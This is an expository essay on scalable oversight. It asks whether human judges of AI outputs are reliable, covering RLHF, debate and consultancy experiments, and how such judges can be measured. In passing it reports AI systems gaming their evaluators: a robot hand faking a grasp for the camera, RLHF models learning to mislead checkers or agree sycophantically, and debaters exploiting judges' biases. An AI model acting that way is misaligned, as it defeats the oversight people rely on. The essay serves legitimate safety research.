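# Whether the reliability of human judges in AI oversight is a neglected question or an answered one

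## Why overseeing AI came to depend on how well people judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it to turn raw language models into assistants that follow instructions, but the method is older than today's chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. OpenAI's announcement of that work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), explains the method with a simulated robot learning a backflip. The robot starts by moving at random. Periodically, a person watches two short clips and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. A second program, the reward model, searches for a scoring rule that would explain the person's choices, and the robot practises to score well under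 that rule for far longer than anyone could watch. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

The robot learns to do whatever scores well, and the scores are predictions of what the person would choose. Nothing in this loop measures the backflip itself, so a mistake the person makes regularly becomes something the robot does. In an example from OpenAI, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the evaluator to be grasping it. The researchers were able to fix this because somebody could tell that the hand was holding nothing. They added thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

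Some rating errors are harmless. If raters slip at random, the slips cancel out once there are enough ratings. A systematic error, meaning one that raters tend to make in the same direction, does not cancel, and training can enlarge it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mechanism for one such error, a preference for answers that agree with a user who is wrong. In the idealised version of RLHF that they analyse, the trained model gives an answer y with probability proportional to

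p(y) · exp(β · r(y)),

where p(y) is the probability before training, r(y) is the learned score and β is how hard the training pushes. Take an invented case. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one in 60 comparisons out of 100, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Under the usual statistical model of such choices, training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. A model that agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time before training would do so about 27% of the time at β = 1 and about 65% at β = 5, although the raters' preference was mild throughout. Real training is messier than the formula, but the bias in the scores is there: when Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models, agreement scored higher on average than correction for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts that contained a user's false belief.

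The problem grows when the AI knows more than the rater. Raters then miss more errors because they lack the knowledge to find them, and training keeps rewarding the errors they miss. If raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones at all, RLHF teaches a model merely to sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report direct evidence of a shift in that direction. They gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers and found that people approved more wrong answers after RLHF, though the model had become no better at the tasks.

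Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making good use of scarce human attention. By 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues) used it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. These methods are still largely a research programme. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI lab using such protocols in production.

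### Debate and consultancy

The question about human judges arose from one of these proposals. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) observe that tasks differ in how much a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block, for an AI to copy. They cannot demonstrate a backflip for a robot but can recognize a good one, and RLHF suits tasks of that kind. On harder tasks, people cannot assess an answer even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. A second AI might point out the flaw, but its objection could be flawed too, and somebody would have to point that out, and so on.

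Debate turns this regress into a game. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. The systems train by playing the game repeatedly, as Go programs do, so that both get better at winning.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates the game with a person choosing a holiday who knows their own tastes but not much about the destinations. Red proposes Alaska and Blue proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there might well choose it. Red objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead. Blue replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Red has no reply, and Bali wins. The judge had to see why each new fact mattered, but did not need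 to know anything about passport services beforehand.

The debate leaves out most of what one could say about Alaska and Bali, such as the heat, the jet lag and the price of the flight. It can be this short because Red chose the objection. A skilled debater picks the objection most likely to succeed, so if it fails, the judge has some reason to think the others would have failed too.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They replace the human judge with a simple algorithm limited to quick computations (technically, polynomial time). Working alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class P. If it can check an answer from a single adviser, it can settle those in NP. If it judges a debate in which both sides play perfectly, it can settle everything in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe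 to be far larger. For example, suppose one debater states how many primes there are below some enormous number, too many for the judge to count. The debater must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half again, and the dispute keeps narrowing until it concerns whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

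A similar result for people arguing in ordinary language would depend on a claim that the proof does not cover. Irving and colleagues state it as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and Askell propose a closely related hypothesis: the best strategy in debate, which is to give whatever argument the judge finds most convincing, leads to true and useful answers. Training rewards the debaters only for winning, so they have no reason to be truthful unless it helps them win.

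The original debate game doesn't require either side to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, reasoning that if the honest side can beat any liar, honesty must be the winning strategy. As a baseline for debate, Michael and colleagues used "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. They designed it as a worst case of RLHF, with one expert of unknown honesty and nobody to object. It is arguably too harsh, because an assistant that picks its own answers may be right much more than half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat for this reason. They also ran open consultancy, where the adviser chooses which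 answer to argue for.

### The argument for studying the judge

Irving and Askell, who both worked at OpenAI at the time, based their argument on the judge's role in debate. When nobody can answer the question being debated independently, the judge's verdict is the only signal the debaters get, so the quality of the outcome depends on the judge. That premise is hard to dispute, and it applies equally to RLHF and other proposals for training AI on human judgment.

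*AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) lists several weaknesses of people as judges. They have biases, such as favouring their own group, and often answer from quick intuition when slower thought would do better. They also lack knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice takes both medicine and law, and some questions call for more specialisms than any one person has. Their mental capacity is limited too, so nobody can work out the best transit system for a city in their head. OpenAI's announcement of the paper adds that people's view of how wrong an action is can change with whether the word "morally" appears in the question.

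People may still be good judges of debates. A biased person may correct the bias once a debater points it out, and someone who would never have found the relevant fact may be able to check it. A theorem cannot establish whether people do this reliably enough. Irving and colleagues had already written that "whether humans are sufficient judges is an empirical question", and they distinguished two ways human judges could prove insufficient. A debate might end in an honest admission that the question is too hard, which they consider fine, or one side might mislead the judge, which they think could be disastrous.

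Irving and Askell also argued that a background in machine learning, which most AI safety researchers had, was not enough preparation for running the experiments. The informal trials they describe support this. In one, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a technical question before a lay judge. The judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never corrected the misunderstanding because he or she couldn't tell what the judge was thinking. In the next debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest side. Another trial used a photograph of a cat or a dog that only the debaters could see. The honest side usually won, but a judge could ruin the test by giving each debater fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent details that quickly. An AI might not, so a win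 obtained this way would be no evidence about AI debate.

This reasoning led to a call for social scientists, especially experimental psychologists, but also economists, political scientists and others used to designing careful studies of people. In a talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference in London in 2018, Askell, who came from formal ethics, had said that philosophy is less useful for running such experiments than one might think. The call for social scientists is the weakest step in the argument, because the trials show that the work needs a particular skill, but not that only people with a social science background have it. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it was hiring social scientists to do the research full time, though the social scientists AI labs later hired have mostly done other work.

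### The threshold idea

Irving and Askell think debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. If a judge is willing to change their mind when someone exposes a bias, an honest debater can win by exposing it, and the verdicts are better than the judge would have reached alone. If the judge likes to hear a prejudice confirmed, the debater who confirms it wins, and training produces debaters who are increasingly skilled at doing so. On this view, debate helps judges above some threshold of ability but leaves those below it worse off than they would be without it.

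In the 2018 talk, Askell called this the "positive amplification threshold", said it depended on a person's goodness as well as their rationality, and described it as speculative. The complexity result gives the idea some support, since Irving and colleagues infer from that result that once a judge is good enough, debate is limited mainly by the debaters' ability. But the result concerns an algorithm that applies its rule without error, and it does not show how often a human judge can make mistakes before the guarantee fails.

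Irving and Askell say the threshold model is only an intuition. The middle region, where debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails, could be very large, and the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also do not know which side of the threshold people are on, if it exists. Variation between questions seems the most damaging of these possibilities, because a judge's record on questions with known answers would then be poor evidence about the questions for which people want debate. In response, they write that "our most powerful intervention is to give up", by which they mean finding out which questions people judge badly and keeping AI systems from pretending to answer those.

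### Seven questions, and people standing in for machines

Irving and Askell divided the problem into seven questions for experimenters:

1. How well do people judge by default, without selection or training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones, preferably without having the right answers to hand?
3. Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can training or practice make people better judges?
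5. Which kinds of question do people answer well?
6. Do restrictions on debaters, such as requiring calm and factual statements, make debates easier to judge?
7. Do groups judge better than individuals, and how should their members work together?

The model for this programme was the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, kept this up for years, and improved further in teams. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. Much depends on whether the skill carries over from one topic to another, because researchers can identify good judges only on questions with known answers, while debate is meant to settle questions without them.

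In 2019 no language model could debate well enough to be worth judging, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judges. They adapted the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a person secretly plays the part of a machine, but dropped the secrecy. The experiments could then start at once and would need no machine learning. Irving and Askell wrote, "The algorithms may change; humans will not," and they expected at least some of the findings to outlast any particular training method.

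Using human debaters also caused problems. The experiment has to test whether the winning strategy is honest, so a debater who lies badly makes the judge look more reliable than they are. Experts in a subject have usually practised explaining it truthfully and may be bad at lying about it. Changing the task can mean finding or retraining debaters before measuring any judges. In 2023, Michael and colleagues partly addressed these problems by recruiting members of New York University's debate team. They also tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as a debater.

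Capable language models have since removed the obstacle. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write 68 debates about detective stories and had 369 people judge one debate each. However, the models followed prompts that specified what to argue and in what style. Irving and Askell wanted to test judges against models that had learned to win by debating each other, which these models had not.

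## What counts as a reliable judge and what would count as an answer

Even with well-trained debaters, an experimenter must still decide what to measure in the judge. "Reliable" could mean that a judge is usually right, knows when to be unsure, reaches the same verdicts as other judges, judges well in unfamiliar subjects, or is hard to persuade of a wrong answer. A judge can have some of these properties without the others, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the rest.

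### Five properties of a judge

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. It means little without a starting point, since random guessing gets about half of two-option questions right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured it twice. Participants judged which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, saw a debate between two AI systems, and judged again. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

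Calibration is the match between how confident a judge is and how often the judge is right. When a well-calibrated judge reports 80% confidence, the verdict is correct about 80% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful, because someone who guesses at random on every two-option question and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Carro and colleagues tested something a little weaker, whether confident verdicts were correct more often than hesitant ones. After a debate, 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those that people gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of verdicts reached that threshold. The scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so it is hard to say whether these people were calibrated, though anyone who meant 85 as a probability was overconfident.

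Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked participants for probabilities and converted them to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability a person gives to the correct answer. This scale penalizes a confident error far more than a hesitant one. A person who gives the correct answer a 40% chance scores −0.4, and one who gives it 1% scores −4.6. Participants were fairly accurate, getting about three-quarters of the questions right. But after researching the AI's answers online, they had become more confident in them, including the wrong ones, which is a worrying sign about their calibration.

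Agreement between judges is easy to measure because it needs no answer key. Two judges will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa, a measure of agreement between judges, is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. A high kappa does not guarantee that the judges are right. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), two AI judges built on Gemini and Claude models looked for solutions to science problems that reached the right answer by a shortcut. Each flagged about 26% of the same 300 solutions, and their kappa was 0.81, which means they gave the same verdict on roughly 93% of the solutions. But the judges tended to miss shortcuts on problems that were beyond their own ability.

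Human experts can also agree on an error. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Disagreement is more informative, because when two judges give opposite answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong.

Transfer means that a judge who does well in one subject also does well in others. The direct test is to have the same people judge several subjects and see whether the same ones do best in each. Irving and Askell suggest that the ability to evaluate an argument might transfer even though knowledge often does not. It might not transfer if good judges rely on rules that suit one kind of question, such as looking for physical evidence, which would help little with contract law. In the detective-story debates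 that Liu and colleagues ran, people who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave reasons.

Carro and colleagues tested a narrower kind of transfer. Some participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. They were right 58% of the time, as often as people who answered the question under debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the 58% was not reliably above chance, and the confidence interval for the difference between the groups ran from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The test also measures whether a corrected belief spreads to a related question, which could happen without the person becoming any better at judging.

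Resistance means that a judge's verdict does not move when one side becomes more persuasive without having better evidence. Liu and colleagues measured it by rewriting only one side's speeches, adding jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early piece of information meant to anchor the judge. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side.

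An accuracy score could almost entirely miss the effect of these tricks, because the extra correct verdicts when the honest side uses them offset the extra errors when the dishonest side does. An AI system in training would still learn that the tricks work. The test was also fairly mild. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate if it moved the verdict of at least one of six AI models toward the rewritten side and moved none away. Training could search through far more arguments for the ones that work on people.

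### Testing people on questions that already have answers

Experimenters can score accuracy, calibration and transfer only on questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions whose answers aren't known. Irving and Askell point out that if people had the answers, they could train the AI on them directly and would not need a judge.

Experimenters usually get around this by questioning people who lack knowledge that the experimenters have. Some experiments hide a text from the judge and let the debaters read it. Others give specialist questions to laypeople. Recchia and colleagues used questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The judge is then in roughly the position of a person overseeing a more knowledgeable AI, and the experimenter can still check whether the verdict is correct.

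Suitable debate questions are hard to find. The wrong answer has to be plausible, and the complete case for the right one has to be too long to fit in the debate, because otherwise an honest debater could write it out. The judge also needs something to check, which rules out Irving and Askell's example of asking how a coin landed when only the debaters have seen it.

Kenton and colleagues object that hiding a text from a judge limits the judge only "artificially", since an AI far more capable than people would also be better at reasoning. A judge who lacks a text may need only the right quotation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this situation from one in which the judge can see the whole task and a proposed answer but must work out whether the answer is correct. Someone reviewing a long computer program that they cannot follow is in the second situation,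 and success with hidden texts is poor evidence of how well they would judge it. Specialist questions come closer to that situation, though a layperson with enough time can often look things up.

A deeper problem is that the answer key contains only what experts already know. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding what a set of safety tests implies about an AI system that nobody can safely test in the situations that matter. An experiment of the usual kind can't include such a task because nobody could write the answer key. If an experiment in 1880 had included a question about the aether, the key would have been wrong, and judges who shared the experts' mistake would have been scored as correct.

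Researchers therefore work in subjects with reliable answer keys. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Google DeepMind study with AI judges, used mathematics, where known answers allowed accurate measurement, according to the team's summary. The team concedes that results may differ on tasks involving value judgments or ambiguous correctness, which matter most for oversight. Answer keys need checking even in ordinary factual subjects. Recchia and colleagues had specialists verify theirs, while Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements without expert review.

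The workaround is still useful, especially when people fail. Irving and Askell expect oversight to become harder as AI systems improve, so a failure on an easy version of the problem is more believable than a success. They also think a finding that one form of debate reliably beats another may be more likely to hold for advanced AI than a finding that either form leads to the truth.

Some tests of judges don't need a full answer key. Irving and Askell suggest debates about job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, which signals race. If a judge's verdict changes with the name, the judge has made a mistake, even if we don't know whom the employer should hire. Such a test can expose a bias, but a judge could pass it and still choose badly.

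### How deference can look like good judgment

Even with a perfect answer key, a person can score well without evaluating the AI's answers. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a person who knows 40 of the answers and guesses on the other 60, getting 15 right by luck, scores 55. If an AI answers 90 correctly, the same person can score 90 by accepting all of its answers.

Suppose the person now sees the AI's answers, answers the questions they know, and accepts the AI's answer on the rest. The person gets the 40 familiar questions right. If the AI's errors are spread evenly across the questions, it is right on 54 of the other 60, so the pair gets 94 right. That beats both the person and the AI alone, but it doesn't show that the person has learned to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. The person caught only the 4 errors among the familiar questions and accepted the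 other 6.

| Answers the person knows | Person alone | AI alone | Person who defers | AI errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | 90 | 94 | 4 of 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 90 | 92 | 2 of 10 |
| 0 | 25 | 90 | 90 | 0 of 10 |

If the person knows a fraction k of the answers and the AI is right on a fraction a, deference scores a + k(1 − a). The advantage over the AI alone is k(1 − a), which shrinks as the questions get harder and as the AI gets better, so it disappears in the situation that scalable oversight is for. Recchia and colleagues identified this strategy while reanalysing earlier data that had seemed to show people overseeing an AI successfully.

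Deferring to an AI that is usually right is a sensible way to get answers. But it gives no useful training signal on questions whose answers the person doesn't know, because the person approves true and false answers alike. Kenton and colleagues saw this pattern in AI judges. When an adviser chose which answer to defend, the judges were as convinced by the wrong choices as by the right ones.

Total accuracy cannot separate deference from real evaluation. Suppose a second person, who knows the same 40 answers, examines the AI's arguments on the other 60 questions. This person finds the correct answer in 3 of the 6 cases where the AI is wrong, but rejects 3 of its 54 correct answers. The total is again 94, though the second person has caught 7 of the AI's 10 errors. Researchers therefore have to report separately how often people accept the AI's correct answers and how often they accept its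 wrong ones.

The experiment also has to compare people who have help with the same people, or similar ones, working alone, and with the AI working alone. If participants record their answers and confidence before they see any AI output, researchers can estimate how well they would have scored by deferring to the AI, and check whether the method does better. Consultancy with an assigned answer can't replace that check, because the adviser is wrong half the time and judges who defer to it will be too. In practice people will usually know that an AI is right most of the time, and so may trust it too much. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend open consultancy as a baseline. All the groups need comparable time and access to sources, and the experiment should include questions about which the judges know almost nothing.

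### Four claims inside one premise

The premise that people can tell a true answer from a convincing false one, given the right help, contains four claims:

1. Help makes people's verdicts more accurate than they would be without it.
2. The gain survives a large gap in knowledge and a fair comparison, including one with deference.
3. The gain survives when an AI system has been optimising its arguments against the judge.
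4. The gain carries over to questions without known answers.

An experiment can support one of these and leave the rest open. A study with hidden texts and untrained debaters bears mainly on the first. Resistance matters most for the third. The fourth requires transfer, but transfer is not enough, since judges might do well across every subject that has an answer key and badly elsewhere. Calibration matters for all of them, because a judge who recognises a hopeless question can decline to answer it. Agreement may help researchers find poor judges, but it does not show that the judges are right.

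Nobody can test the fourth claim directly. Researchers could instead ask people to judge questions whose answers will only become known later, such as forecasts, or make the questions gradually harder and see whether performance declines predictably. Both methods require a right answer to exist. The research agenda *Cognitive Science*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise assumes that the quality of an AI's output is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it yet. Disputes that would persist among fully informed people are a different problem, and better judges might not resolve them.

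### What "answered" and "neglected" mean

A claim is answered when several independent experiments with human judges, using the comparisons above, give consistent results that are precise enough to guide a developer's decision. Repeated failures under good conditions would answer a claim as well as repeated successes. A single experiment, or several on one kind of question, answers it at most in part. Results with AI judges can suggest what to test but cannot establish how people behave.

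A question is neglected when few people and little money go into it compared with how much depends on the answer and how much researchers could still learn. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), call the cognitive and social properties of the human judgments used in alignment "strikingly under-examined". They are well placed to know, but they are also arguing for a research programme on the subject, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, made a similar appeal in 2019. Counts of researchers, grants and experiments would be better evidence of neglect.

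A list of open questions would not be enough to show that a question is neglected. AISI's agenda says its compilers knew of no earlier work on whether small changes to an oversight procedure can drastically change its outcome when people take part. That was good evidence that the question was unanswered. But AISI published the agenda to attract research on such questions, so someone may already be working on any question it lists.

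A question can be partly answered and still neglected. Carro and colleagues obtained some first results on whether several judges do better than one, in an area they describe as underexplored. A question can also remain unanswered despite getting attention. Several teams have trained AI debaters against AI judges since 2024, but Carro and colleagues still describe preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open challenge. More researchers might help, but lack of attention is not the obvious reason the problem remains unsolved.

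## Whether AI debate makes people's judgments more accurate

The most modest claim in the premise is that help makes people's judgments more accurate. Four experiments in which people judged debates support this claim. The gains range from about 7 percentage points to more than 30, and are largest when debaters can show the judge passages that the judge knows are genuine.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

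Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Most readers got the questions wrong after 45 seconds with the story but right when they had unlimited time. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question and two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. Judges had almost nothing else to go on, and in 91% of debates they began within five points of 50% confidence.

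The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, were 12 undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and one master's student. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 consultancies with a single adviser. If the two methods worked equally well, a gap at least that large would occur about 4% of the time (p = .04). The comparison is imperfect because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June, and the mix of participants changed over those months.

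Judges were more accurate in debates than in consultancies, even though they saw less of the story. By the end of a session, debaters had revealed 3.5% of it on average, and consultants 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that claims made without quotes are more believable when an opponent can dispute them. If one debater says that the captain knew about the sabotage and the other doesn't dispute it, the judge can probably believe it. A consultant has no opponent to dispute false claims. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer and the judge failed to get them to reveal the decisive passage.

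In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same collection of stories and questions but had language models debate instead. For each turn, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo drafted 16 arguments, and a model picked the one it rated most persuasive. Each debate lasted three rounds and had a 900-word limit. The team recruited 30 judges through an annotation company, trained them, and kept the 21 who did best on agreement with the other judges and quality of explanations.

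People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Consultancy raised this to 78% and debate to 88%. In earlier work, people who could read the whole story scored 89% on questions of this difficulty. Khan and colleagues kept only the clearest questions, so readers would probably have scored higher on those. Even so, debate seems to have made up for most of the accuracy judges lost by not reading the story.

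Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who read a finished transcript. This is surprising because in Irving and Askell's informal trials, judges stopped misunderstanding the debate once they could ask questions. Perhaps judges are less likely to misunderstand a debate about a short story than one about theoretical computer science.

Both experiments depend heavily on the highlighted quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

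### Whether stronger debaters lead to better verdicts

Debate would be of little use for overseeing advanced AI if it worked only with unskilled debaters. In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancies with people. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate lost its advantage, with judges right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. So as the arguing got more skilful, judges appeared to become more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy, but the samples were too small to establish either change.

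Khan and colleagues tested the same pattern more systematically. They made 20 debaters out of four language models, mainly by varying how many drafts a selecting model could choose from, and had them play a tournament. Each debater received a rating like a chess player's, based on how often it won, regardless of whether it was right. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions. The higher the rating, the more often the judge chose the correct answer. Strong debaters were more persuasive on either side, but the improvement was greater when they defended the correct answer. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate.

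This result is often quoted in support of debate, but the judge in the tournament was GPT-4-Turbo. The 88% accuracy for human judges comes from one strong debater, so it cannot show whether people's accuracy rises as debaters become more persuasive. Picking the best of 16 drafts is also mild optimization pressure compared with training a model to win.

There is still some reason to expect people to benefit from better debaters. Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every debate that a human judge got wrong, and the most common problem was a weak case from the honest side, usually because it had chosen its quotations badly. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had used the evidence poorly in 46% of their judges' mistakes. A more skilful honest debater would avoid some of these errors, but it would also face a more skilful liar, and neither experiment can show which improvement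 would affect human judges' accuracy more.

### People who already have an opinion

People overseeing an AI will often have prior views about the question they are judging, which nobody has about the plot of an obscure story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 68 with strong views as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. They then went through three rounds with two debaters or one consultant, all played by GPT-4o, and decided again. The debaters and consultants could cite both reliable web pages and misinformation.

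The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change. Across COVID-19 and climate claims, accuracy was 4 to 10 points higher after debate than after consultancy. The advantage was greatest for people with mainstream views. On COVID-19 claims, it was 15.2 points for them and 4.7 points for sceptics.

Those two figures are differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, not each group's gain from debate. In the COVID-19 sessions, debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, from 64.2% to 71.1% for mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% for sceptics. Consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3% but lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. About half of debate's 15-point advantage among mainstream judges therefore comes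 from consultancy making them less accurate. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. It is unclear why mainstream judges were easier to mislead. Debate's 4.7-point advantage among sceptics could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

The order of the sessions is a more serious weakness. All 68 people judged consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised, and probably more careful, than the people they were compared with. This problem affects the 7-point improvement from before to after a debate less, but careful people may also learn more from a debate.

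### A cleaner test, and its low starting point

Carro and colleagues avoided practice effects by having each person judge only one exchange. They recruited a total of 507 native English speakers for five experiments through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. In one pair of statements about American policy in the 1970s, the true one was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. The model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each, and participants agreed not to look anything up.

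In the main comparison, 92 people read a debate and 80 questioned a consultant. The rise in accuracy after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, was statistically reliable (p = .028, after a correction for the number of tests), while consultancy moved accuracy from 51.3% to 48.8%. The number of people behind each percentage makes the result easier to interpret:

| Method and prior belief about the topic | People | Right before | Right after |
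|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 29 | 33 |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 9 | 20 |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 29 | 28 |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 12 | 11 |

After reading a debate, 19 people switched to the correct answer and 4 switched away from it, which is good evidence that the debates helped. But the group began below the 50% that guessing would achieve, mainly because people with a false belief about the topic got only 9 of 45 questions right. Accuracy rose by 16 percentage points, and replacing everyone's first answer with a coin flip would have raised it by about 9. Coin flips would equal or beat the final score of 53 out of 92 about one time in eleven. People with a false belief were still wrong more often than right after the debate.

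Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs and overturned few correct ones. That matters for oversight, where a judge may well start out wrong, but a judge who is right 58% of the time is still unreliable.

The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks, because the consultancy group started 10 points higher and so had less to correct. The two groups finished 9 points apart, a difference that often occurs by chance in samples of this size.

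More data from the same project help here. Two further groups read a debate and gave individual verdicts before discussing the question with anyone. Both started close to chance. One, with 127 people, went from 52.0% to 63.0%, and the other, with 105, from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither gain was statistically reliable alone. Added to the original 92, though, they make 324 people, of whom 48% were right before the debate and 59% after it. A gain of about 10 points is a better estimate of the effect than 16, and 59% of 324 is well above what guessing would give. (What the discussions and group votes added is a separate matter.)

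The gain is a little disappointing, because the dishonest debater had a hard case to make. On every topic, that debater had to deny that researchers had achieved something or were making progress on it. In the debate about supersonic flight, for example, the dishonest debater had to maintain that no aircraft could reliably reach such speeds for commercial use, while the opponent pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Participants could have settled the matter by checking that fact, but they had no way to do so and no verified quotations. This may explain much of the gap between their 59% and the 88% that Khan and colleagues found, though Khan's judges were also trained, selected and given longer debates.

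### Confidence after a debate

If confident verdicts are usually right, a developer could train on those and discard the rest. When Khan and colleagues dropped every debate verdict below 75% confidence, 65% of the verdicts remained, and 94% of those were correct. Filtering by confidence worked less well on the verdicts that Carro and colleagues pooled from their debate and discussion experiments. Keeping only the most confident verdicts removed nearly three-quarters of the data, and a quarter of the remaining verdicts were wrong.

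In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a session with a consultant, while their accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, their confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

Two of the experiments also scored people's stated probabilities in a way that penalises confident mistakes. Michael and colleagues gave judges

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally assigned to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Someone who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates between people and −1.24 after consultancies with people. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of the consultancy score. Without it, the judges would still have scored slightly worse than someone who always said 50%, even though 74% of their verdicts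 were right. Their confident errors cost them more than their correct verdicts earned.

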